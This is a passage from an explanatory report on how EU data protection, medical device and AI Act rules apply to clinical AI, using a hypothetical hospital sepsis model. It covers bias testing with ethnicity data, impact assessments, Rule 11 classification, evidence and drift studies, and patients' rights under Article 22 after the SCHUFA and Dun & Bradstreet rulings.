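Some critics find the permission too uncertain to use. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not define the methods for detecting and correcting bias, so a developer cannot easily tell which data a sound test strictly requires. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that providers left to interpret the conditions may do so inconsistently and weaken data protection, and that mistakes can lead to severe fines. A cautious company may decide it is safer not to test for bias.

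The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines that should cover bias detection. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia (2026) expected a draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. She also quoted Stephan Geering, privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, who said of the amended rules that "the balance isn't quite right yet."

Others worry that the exception will make collecting sensitive data normal. The privacy professionals' association IAPP sets out their case in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*. Stored data on ethnicity can leak or lead to further stigma, organisations could abuse the exception, and a developer may fail to build a fair model even with the data. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes the GDPR's ban as preventive protection, because an organisation that cannot learn a characteristic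 cannot discriminate on it.

That last argument is much weaker for machine learning, since networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray without anyone recording it. Leaving race unrecorded then mainly prevents people from noticing what the model does. The risk of leaks and abuse is more serious, and is a good reason to keep the data inside the hospital.

### Testing without ethnicity records

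The first condition requires developers to consider alternatives. Several exist, but Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness versus privacy* warns that researchers have studied them too little.

**Proxies.** A developer can guess ethnicity from surnames, languages or places of birth, but wrong guesses can make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose the sepsis model catches 80% of cases in the majority and 60% in a minority, and 70 of every 100 patients with a "minority" surname belong to the minority. The measured rate for patients with those surnames is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%, so the gap appears to be 14 percentage points instead of 20. The developer needs some true ethnicity data to know how often the guesses are wrong. Guessing may also fall under Article 9, because the CJEU ruled in 2022 that the Article covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

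Clustering software sorts people into groups using the available data and looks for groups the algorithm treats differently. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* applied this method to a system that selected students for grant fraud checks based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The tool pointed to disparities between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. These disparities were already known because the national statistics office had supplied aggregate figures on students' origins. Without such figures, an auditor would see an unusual cluster but could not confirm that it was related to ethnicity.

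Hospitals can ask patients to state their ethnicity for a bias test, with explicit consent, but recruiting enough volunteers is difficult. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, they need about 62 sepsis cases from the group in question. If 5% of ward patients develop sepsis, that means about 1,240 volunteers from one minority. People who distrust the hospital or do not speak its language are less likely to take part, and the model may work worst for them.

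**Trusted third parties.** A statistics office can link the model's results to its own population data and return only totals, as in the Dutch case. The developer then never handles sensitive data and does not need Article 4a, though the office needs its own legal ground. This is probably the best option in countries with good population registers. Published averages cannot replace this link because, as Van Bekkum notes, public figures on ethnicity by postcode describe the general population, which may differ from the people the system assesses.

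**Synthetic data.** Artificial patients can have an ethnicity only if the generator learned about ethnicity from real records or its developer made assumptions about it. In the second case, a bias test measures those assumptions. Invented cases work for testing language models, which are given the patient's background in the case description, but not for testing a sepsis model that receives only pulse readings and blood results.

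### What must happen when a test finds bias

The GDPR contains no explicit ban on discrimination, but Article 5 requires controllers to process data fairly. A hospital would have trouble calling its processing fair if it knew its model missed more sepsis in one group and kept using it unchanged. The regulation does not prescribe a remedy. The hospital could lower the alarm threshold for everyone, which would catch more cases in every group without using anyone's ethnicity but would also cause more false alarms. It could also demand a retrained model or stop using the software. A company that never processes the patients' data has no duty under the GDPR to treat them fairly.

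EU equality law prohibits both direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A single alarm threshold that misses more cases in one ethnic group could be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. A hospital can defend the threshold by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. That defence would be weak if a better version of the model were available.

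Correcting bias with better labels and more varied training data raises few problems under equality law. Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity, however, treats patients differently because of their origin. A patient in a group with a higher threshold could complain of direct discrimination, which is far harder to justify than indirect discrimination. The law lets countries permit measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but a hospital would need legal advice before relying on this.

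### Where patients lack protection

The GDPR's special categories only partly overlap with the characteristics that EU equality directives protect, and most of the protection in those directives applies only to work.

| Characteristic | Special-category data under the GDPR? | Do EU equality directives cover it in health care? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes, but care may reflect physical differences |
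| Age | No | No, only at work |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | No, only at work |
| Religion, sexual orientation | Yes | No, only at work |
| Genetic traits | Yes | No |
| Income, homelessness | No | No |

A model that underserves patients over 80 therefore may not breach any EU equality directive, though many national laws go further. A 2008 Commission proposal would have extended protection in health care to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but it needed every government's agreement and did not get it for more than 15 years. EU law is also weak on combinations of characteristics. In *Parris* (2016), a pension case, the CJEU refused to recognise discrimination based on two characteristics together where neither was enough on its own. For the same reason, a model that fails only women in one ethnic minority might not count as discriminatory.

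Even a protected patient must present facts that suggest discrimination before the hospital has to disprove it. One missed diagnosis does not show how the model treats her group, and she cannot see other patients' results. Under Article 77 of the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a developer's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system. This could help her considerably if the developer tested for ethnic bias, but the documentation will contain no such test if nobody recorded ethnicity.

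## What must a developer show before and after a clinical AI is put into use?

Before hospitals use the sepsis model on a ward, they and the company must produce evidence under the GDPR, the MDR and the AI Act. Some of these duties continue for as long as the software is in use.

| Stage | Who | What they must produce | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company and the three hospitals | A DPIA, records of processing and an agreement on who does what | GDPR |
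| Before sale | The company | A stated purpose, a risk class, a clinical evaluation, technical documentation and a notified body's certificate | MDR |
| Before sale, from 2 August 2028 | The company | Evidence on AI risks, training data, accuracy and robustness, plus automatic logs and instructions for use | AI Act |
| Before use | Each hospital | Its own DPIA and, if the company handles patient data for it, a contract | GDPR |
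| During use | The company | Safety monitoring, incident reports and regular safety reports | MDR |
| During use | Each hospital | An updated DPIA when risks change, and notice of data breaches to the authority, normally within 72 hours | GDPR |
| During use, from 2 August 2028 | Each hospital | Trained supervisors, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | AI Act |

### Design, records and contracts

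Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a project while they are still planning it. The sepsis partners could, for example, train the model inside the hospitals' own computer systems, replace admission dates with hours since admission, and leave out doctors' letters. This duty does not apply to a company that only sells software and never handles patient data, so a hospital that wants such features has to ask for them in the purchase contract.

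Each controller also keeps a written record of its purposes, the kinds of data it uses, who receives them, when it plans to delete them and how it protects them. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are often exempt, but not if they use health data.

If the company runs the model on its own servers as the hospital's processor, Article 28 requires a contract that binds the company to the hospital's documented instructions. The company must also keep the data secure, get the hospital's permission before using a subcontractor such as a cloud host, allow audits, and return or delete the data when the service ends. The hospital should look closely at any clause that lets the company keep data to improve its product, because keeping data for that purpose would make the company a controller.

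### The impact assessment, step by step

The sepsis project needs at least two DPIAs. The partners write one before training, and each hospital that later uses the model needs one for its own patients. The company can supply a draft, but the hospital remains responsible for its DPIA.

1. **Describe the processing.** The hospital sets out which data the model receives, where they go, who sees the score and how long anyone keeps it.
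2. **Test whether it is necessary and proportionate.** If a model with 40 inputs finds almost as many cases as one with 300, the partners will struggle to justify the other 260.
3. **Identify the risks to patients.** These include physical harm and discrimination as well as loss of privacy. Damage to the hospital's reputation does not count.
4. **Choose remedies.** The hospital then estimates how much risk remains.
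5. **Consult.** The hospital must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of patients or their representatives where appropriate.
6. **Decide.** If the remaining risk is still high, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply and can take six more.

Many organisations rate how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be, though the GDPR does not prescribe a scale.

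Suppose a company employee copies the training records to a laptop, and a thief takes the laptop. The harm could be severe, because the records include diagnoses such as HIV. The partners can make such a theft much less likely by keeping the records on the hospitals' systems and letting the company's staff work on them remotely, with downloads blocked and every login recorded. They can also replace names with codes, so that a thief would have more trouble linking a record to a person.

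When the laboratory's computer system fails, many models fill in the missing blood results with typical values, so a patient who is getting worse may receive a low score. The hospital can test for this by deleting the blood results from old records. If the model finds 80 of 100 sepsis cases with the results and only 55 without them, an outage could make it miss another 25. During such an outage, the software should display "no score" instead of a low score, and nurses should go back to checking patients by hand until the results return.

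Hospitals do not have to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders rarely find out whether one was thorough or a mere formality. Data protection authorities do punish organisations that fail to carry one out. Italy's authority cited a missing DPIA against both the Friuli health authorities and IQVIA. The maximum fine for this breach alone is €10 million or, for larger companies, 2% of worldwide turnover.

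### Intended purpose and Rule 11

Under the MDR, the manufacturer states what its software is for, and this "intended purpose" determines most of the manufacturer's other duties. Software that predicts a patient's disease is a medical device, but software that uses the same records to forecast how many beds a ward will need is not. Advertising counts as part of the stated purpose, so a manufacturer cannot label its software "for information only" while advertising that it detects sepsis early.

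The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I.

A literal reading of Rule 11 might put the sepsis model in class III, because untreated sepsis can kill. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which the national authorities work together, the class also depends on how strongly the software influences the decision, so an alert that prompts a nurse to examine a patient would probably be in class IIb.

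A notified body must audit the manufacturer's quality management and check the technical documentation before any product above class I can carry the CE mark. A hospital that builds a model only for its own wards can avoid this review if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It is unclear how this exemption works under the AI Act (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*).

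### Clinical evaluation

The company must show that the software benefits patients and that the benefits outweigh the risks. For software, EU guidance divides this clinical evaluation into three parts, which for the sepsis model would be:

- **Scientific basis.** Published research links the model's output to sepsis.
- **Technical performance.** The software calculates the score correctly from the data that real hospitals send it.
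- **Clinical performance.** The model finds enough cases, with few enough false alarms, in the patients for whom the company intends it.

The MDR does not generally require a randomised trial for class IIb software. A developer can use published studies, data on an equivalent product or its own tests on stored records, if the notified body considers them sufficient. A sepsis model can therefore reach the market with good evidence that it recognises sepsis but no evidence that using it reduces deaths.

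Deciding how much evidence is enough is partly a matter of judgement. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. Semedo and colleagues report that none exist for AI medical devices, and that some companies use American guidance to get through the European procedure.

### How much evidence do products on the market have?

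Radiology has the best surveys of the evidence for clinical AI. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products and found none for 64. Only 18 had a study that measured more than accuracy, such as the effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health.

In a follow-up under the same main title, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 173 products, using studies published up to March 2023. The share of products with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18% to 31%. But the share of studies conducted independently of the manufacturer had fallen from 49% to 45%, and the share that followed patients forward in time, instead of using stored data, from 19% to 16%.

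The remaining third of products may have had evidence that only the notified body saw. The MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a hospital that wants to buy class IIb sepsis software has to ask the company for its results. Some of the products reached the market under the older, weaker rules. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), devices approved under those rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class and subject to conditions.

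### Why performance falls in a new hospital

The best-known warning concerns a sepsis model that the American company Epic built into its hospital record system and hundreds of hospitals used. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 63% on a scale where 50% is guessing, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

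Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic has since revised the model, so the figures do not describe the current version. But a European hospital could easily have the same experience with another product, since hospitals differ in their patients, their laboratory equipment and how often nurses take measurements.

Models can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of images from one and about 1% from the other. Networks could identify an image's source almost perfectly, and the source alone helped to predict pneumonia. On the scale used for Epic's model, the network scored 93% on new images from the same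 two institutions but 82% on images from a third.

A careful hospital will run a new model for some weeks before nurses see any alerts, and compare its scores with what happens to the patients. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, 2,000 patients will include about 100 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The hospital needs to check its legal basis for this test, because the Royal Free case suggests that such testing may not count as care.

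### Why performance falls over time

A model can become less accurate as treatments, patients or record systems change, a process known as drift. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built models on one year of data from American veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk well, but increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would miss the overestimation, and nurses would receive more and more false alarms.

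Change can also be sudden. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that when Covid-19 reached these hospitals, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis, but they all gave nurses more to check at a very busy time.

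A successful model can appear to get worse. Suppose 100 alerts are correct, and prompt treatment stops 30 of those patients from developing full sepsis. The records then contain 70 correct alerts and 30 that look false. If the company trains the next version on these records, the model may learn to ignore early signs.

The MDR requires the company to keep looking for problems after sale. It must have a surveillance plan, update its safety report every year for a class IIb device, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Incident reports depend on someone noticing the failure. If the model fails to flag a patient who later dies of sepsis, staff may not connect the death to the software.

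### What the AI Act adds

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. According to Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI devices and mainly excludes those in class I. An AI feature that only makes a device more convenient, such as by rearranging the menus on an ultrasound machine, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

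For the sepsis model, the company will have these main duties:

- **Risk management.** It must look for risks throughout the model's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as using an adult model on children.
- **Data governance.** It must document where the training records came from and how it labelled them, and examine them for gaps and bias. Article 4a lets it use sensitive data for this under strict conditions.
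- **Technical documentation.** It must describe the model's design and tests in enough detail for others to check, and keep the documents for ten years.
- **Logging.** The software must automatically record events, so that investigators can find out, for instance, which version of the model was running and when it raised an alert.
- **Instructions for use.** Hospitals must learn how accurate the model is, where it is known to fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.
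- **Human oversight.** The design must let staff understand the model's limits and override it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The model must perform consistently, cope with errors such as a faulty pulse reading, and resist attacks.

The hospital, as deployer, must follow the company's instructions, have trained people supervise the system, and ensure that any data it enters suit the system's purpose. If it suspects a danger, it must stop using the system and inform the company and the authority. It must also tell its staff about the system before putting it into use, and use the company's instructions when writing its DPIA. The MDR, which mainly regulates manufacturers, has no comparable list for hospitals.

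### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In health, these include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or sets health insurance prices. AI in medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

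Public hospitals that use stand-alone high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. They may refer to their DPIA instead of repeating its analysis. The sepsis model does not need a fundamental rights assessment, because it is high-risk as a medical device.

Products already on the market are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. If the company sells the first copy of its model in July 2028, it can therefore keep selling the same model without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving software that needs regular updates.

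### How developers update a model

Manufacturers usually freeze a clinical model before they sell it, so it does not learn from new patients between versions. Under the MDR, the notified body must approve changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not when a learning system changes in ways the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. MedTech Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, asked the EU to clarify how "substantial modification" relates to "significant change", the term used for medical devices.

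The European Commission wants the MDR to cover planned updates through "predetermined change control plans". American regulators already accept such plans, mostly for software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). For example, the sepsis company and its notified body could agree that the company may retrain the model every six months on the same kinds of data. Each new version would have to find at least 80% of cases in a fixed set of test records and perform no worse for any large patient group. A version for children would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

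This is a sensible way to deal with drift if the tests are strict. A company that reuses the same test records for years may gradually tune its model to them, so the plan should also require new test records.

### The dispute over double regulation

Industry groups object that the AI Act and the MDR impose two sets of rules on the same product. During the negotiations on Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Almost none of the AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU puts AI rules into the product laws instead. According to MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Parliament wanted to keep the safeguards but have notified bodies check them within the MDR procedure.

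The attempt failed on 7 May 2026, when the negotiators adopted the Council's position and kept devices in Section A. Industrial machinery, however, moved to Section B after pressure from Germany (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

Device makers received some concessions. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where AI Act duties may be limited because the MDR already gives equal or better protection. These rules may not reduce the overall level of protection or limit hospitals' duties as deployers. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two laws. Companies already need only one conformity assessment, because a notified body with the necessary AI expertise can check both sets of requirements together.

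MedTech Europe argues that the MDR is already rigorous, and that the extra layer adds paperwork and delays without making devices safer. Semedo and colleagues found similar complaints in the academic literature. Of the 70 studies they reviewed, 62 described problems with the regulatory framework, including the two laws' different approaches to risk management. The review shows that the complaint is common, but it doesn't measure how much time or money the overlap takes.

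Consumer, doctor, pharmacist and hospital organisations argued the opposite in a joint letter, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026). They argue that legislators have already removed most of the duplication, since companies need only one set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity. In their view, an exemption would remove the rules on biased training data and human oversight, and device law provides no basis for the deployers' duties.

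The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from these checks, and manufacturers save money without them.

Industry argues convincingly that standards are missing and terms are unclear. Its claim that the MDR already covers the same issues is weaker, because the MDR sets general requirements for software performance but has no detailed rules on training data or bias.

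### The pending revision of the MDR

The dispute now concerns the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR (COM(2025) 1023), which would move medical devices to Section B after all. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would later update the MDR's safety requirements to take account of the AI Act, and could add detailed technical specifications.

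The main disagreement is therefore about whether equivalent duties would be in force when the exemption begins. For machinery, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules in time for 2 August 2028. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators to drop the exemption for medical devices or else copy the AI Act's high-risk requirements and deployers' duties into the MDR. Copying them looks like the most promising compromise because it would give industry a single rulebook without leaving a gap in protection.

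Other parts of the proposal would reduce the evidence that companies must show:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class. A Commission official quoted by Al-Faruque said the aim was to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients.
- For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would examine the technical documents of one representative product instead of checking more widely.
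- Published studies of a device could count as clinical data without peer review.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would still review them periodically.
- Companies would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that did not involve a death, a serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health.

The Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year across all medical devices. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying there were no viable alternatives to the measures. Without one, it is hard to judge how much they might reduce safety. Software that drops to class I would also normally stop being high-risk under the current AI Act.

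Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026, approving a version that largely keeps the Commission's text with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband called the result a missed opportunity for patient safety and again objected to exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept them at least in part. The joint letter praised Parliament's internal market committee for rejecting the exemption in an earlier draft opinion.

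The full Parliament has not yet voted on the revision, but the Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica reported that the vote would take place in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Unless that text takes effect before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's duties will start to apply to medical devices on that date, except where the Commission has limited them.

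## When may an algorithm decide about a patient, and what explanation is owed?

A CE mark allows a company to sell a clinical AI system, but it does not entitle a hospital to let the system decide about a patient on its own. Article 22 of the GDPR limits such decisions. Other GDPR articles determine what the hospital must tell patients about the software, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some systems.

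### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this is a prohibition in principle, so a hospital can breach it even if no patient objects. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of these effects.

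The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only where there is a decision. Meszaros and colleagues distinguish decisions from profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate a person. A program that predicts how ill a Covid-19 patient will become creates a profile, while one that determines on its own whether the patient can leave hospital makes a decision. A program that lists patients by age does neither.

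The decision must also lack meaningful human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and actually considers the case. A nurse who clicks "confirm" on every result does not meet this standard. Meszaros and colleagues note that experts still debate how closely a doctor must check the software's output.

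Finally, the effect must be serious. Refusing a patient treatment or moving her down an emergency queue would normally qualify. Meszaros and colleagues think health care decisions generally meet this condition, but moving a routine check-up from Tuesday to Wednesday probably does not.

### The stricter rule for health data

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when a contract with the person requires them, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU expects these to include the same three rights.

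Article 22(4) further restricts fully automated decisions that use special-category data, which includes health data. Such decisions are allowed only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. The exception for medical care, which hospitals rely on when they run a clinical model, does not permit them. The three hospitals in the sepsis project can therefore lawfully calculate a patient's risk every hour without her consent, but they could not let the model start or withhold treatment by itself on the same legal ground.

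Many emergency patients are too ill to consent, and a patient who refuses consent must be able to get a human decision without serious disadvantage. A national law would suit hospitals better than consent, but it would have to be proportionate and protect patients against errors and discrimination. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern children. The Commission has proposed changes to Article 22, but its proposed GDPR amendments were not yet law when the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

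### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Clinical software usually produces a score, and a member of staff then acts on it. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA case) suggests that the staff member does not always make the decision, because the court rejected a similar argument that the human always does.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went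 to court.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. According to the German court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore applied to the score even though a bank employee was involved in the lending decision.

The judges also noted that SCHUFA's reading would have created a gap. The agency could have refused to explain the score by saying it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

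The ruling applies most directly to a company that calculates health scores as a controller in its own right and sends them to clinics or insurers. When a hospital runs a model on its own patients, the same organisation produces the score and acts on it, so the gap in legal protection is smaller because the patient can ask the hospital about both. But the judges used the gap only to support a conclusion they had already drawn from the broad meaning of "decision", so their reasoning probably extends to hospitals. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a clinical system.

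### An alarm that a doctor weighs

Suppose the sepsis model raises an alarm, a nurse examines the patient, and a doctor considers the findings and orders antibiotics. The doctor has made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. This is the most settled clinical case, as long as the examination is real and the doctor is free to ignore the alarm.

Patients who trigger no alarm usually get too little attention in this discussion. If nurses keep up their normal rounds, the model only adds a chance of catching sepsis. If the hospital cuts the rounds because it trusts the model, a patient with a low score may go hours without anyone checking on her. The score then largely determines her care, and the hospital would find it much harder to say that a person had decided.

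### A triage score that staff follow by routine

In an emergency department, software might assign each patient an urgency category that the triage nurse can change. If nurses almost never change it, the situation resembles SCHUFA, and a patient placed in too low a category may wait dangerously long. A court could well find that the software makes the decision. But the question is still open, because the nurse sees the patient in person and owes the patient professional duties that a bank clerk does not owe a loan applicant.

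Staff may agree with the software because it is right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they follow it blindly. For example, nurses working alone might put 100 of every 1,000 patients in a different category from the software. If they change only ten of its categories when they can see the score, they agree with it 99% of the time, but it has determined the category of 90 patients whom they would have judged differently. A hospital can measure this influence by asking nurses to record their own category before the score appears. It could also make that order permanent, and would then have a good argument that Article 22 does not apply.

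### Normal scans with no human reader

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, software that can report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. The reports it makes without a radiologist are the clearest case for applying Article 22, since no person looks at the image before the report goes out. If the software misses a tumour, the patient may lose months of treatment.

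A family doctor who receives a report of a normal X-ray will usually rely on it, much as the bank relied on SCHUFA's score, although a hospital could argue that the doctor who ordered the X-ray still decides what to do next. A correct "normal" result can fall under Article 22 even if it harms nobody, because the article requires only a significant effect, and ending the search for a disease is significant for most patients with symptoms. The hospital could more easily argue that the effect is not significant when the X-ray is a routine check of a healthy job applicant.

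If Article 22 applies, the hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that authorises the practice. The MDR is unlikely to serve as that law, because it regulates the safety of devices and does not give patients a right to contest a device's results. A company may therefore be free to sell autonomous software that many hospitals cannot lawfully use autonomously without each patient's explicit consent. No court has yet confirmed this. A hospital can avoid the problem by having a radiologist read every scan, but it would then lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

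### Notices and access to data

A hospital must tell patients how it uses their data, whether or not software makes any decisions. Article 13 of the GDPR applies when the hospital collects data from the patient, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a family doctor. The notice must cover the purposes, the legal basis, the recipients, how long the hospital keeps the data and the patient's rights. A hospital that uses the sepsis model could meet most of these duties with a leaflet on admission.

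If the hospital makes decisions that fall under Article 22, the notice must also mention them and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", their significance and likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the patient to the same information on request, normally within one month. The GDPR requires this information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so hospitals may provide it for other software too, but those two words are a weak basis for a duty to do so.

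A patient can ask for her score even if a doctor made the decision, because the score is personal data about her. She can also ask for the pulse readings and blood results that the model used. She doesn't have to give reasons for asking, and the first copy is free. If a nurse typed a pulse of 180 instead of 80, she can have the error corrected.

Patients whose records were used only to train the model have no right to an explanation of its logic under Article 15(1)(h), because the training involved no decision about them. They are still entitled to notice of this use, subject to exceptions for research.

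### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

The CJEU decided what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

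An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

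The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that people affected by an automated decision have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. They need this explanation to use their rights under Article 22, since nobody can effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how.

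Neither a complex formula nor a description of every calculation step meets this standard. Both may be complete, but most people could not understand them, and the GDPR requires information that is concise and easy to understand. A controller also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

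A hospital that uses a neural network cannot explain a result to a patient by giving her the network's parameters or by saying that nobody understands them. It must also explain the version of the model that produced her result, so it needs a record of which version was running at the time.

### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A controller that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data. For example, some clinical software shows similar earlier patients to support its result, and a hospital could not simply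 pass on those patients' records.

This procedure gives companies some protection, because the patient does not automatically receive the secret information. But it puts hospitals in a difficult position, because the hospital, as the controller, owes the explanation, while the company is usually the one that knows how the model works. The purchase contract should therefore require the company to supply the information that patients, authorities and courts may need. Otherwise, the hospital could end up like the bank in SCHUFA, which used a score it could not explain.

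### An explanation for a patient with a sepsis alert

Suppose the sepsis model flags a patient and she asks why. The hospital could write:

> On 3 March at 2 p.m., the hospital's software estimated that you had an 18% risk of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It alerts a nurse when the estimate reaches 10%. The software compares your age, pulse, temperature, blood results and medication with patterns from the records of earlier patients. Your fast pulse (118), your temperature (38.9 °C) and your high white blood cell count raised the estimate the most. If your pulse had been 85 and everything else had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 8% and the software would not have alerted the nurse. About three in ten alerts are correct, and the software misses about two in ten patients who develop sepsis. After your alert, a nurse examined you, and a doctor ordered more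 blood tests and prescribed antibiotics. You can ask for a copy of the data that the software used and have mistakes corrected. If you disagree with the result, you can say so and ask a doctor to review it.

The figures are invented but consistent with each other. About 30% of alerts are correct if 5% of patients develop sepsis and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

The letter names the data, describes the method in general terms, gives the result and shows how a different pulse would have changed it. The hospital can calculate that change by rerunning the same version of the model with only the pulse altered. The example shows only how the software responds, since a patient with a pulse of 85 can still have sepsis. Whether explanations of neural networks are reliable is a separate technical question.

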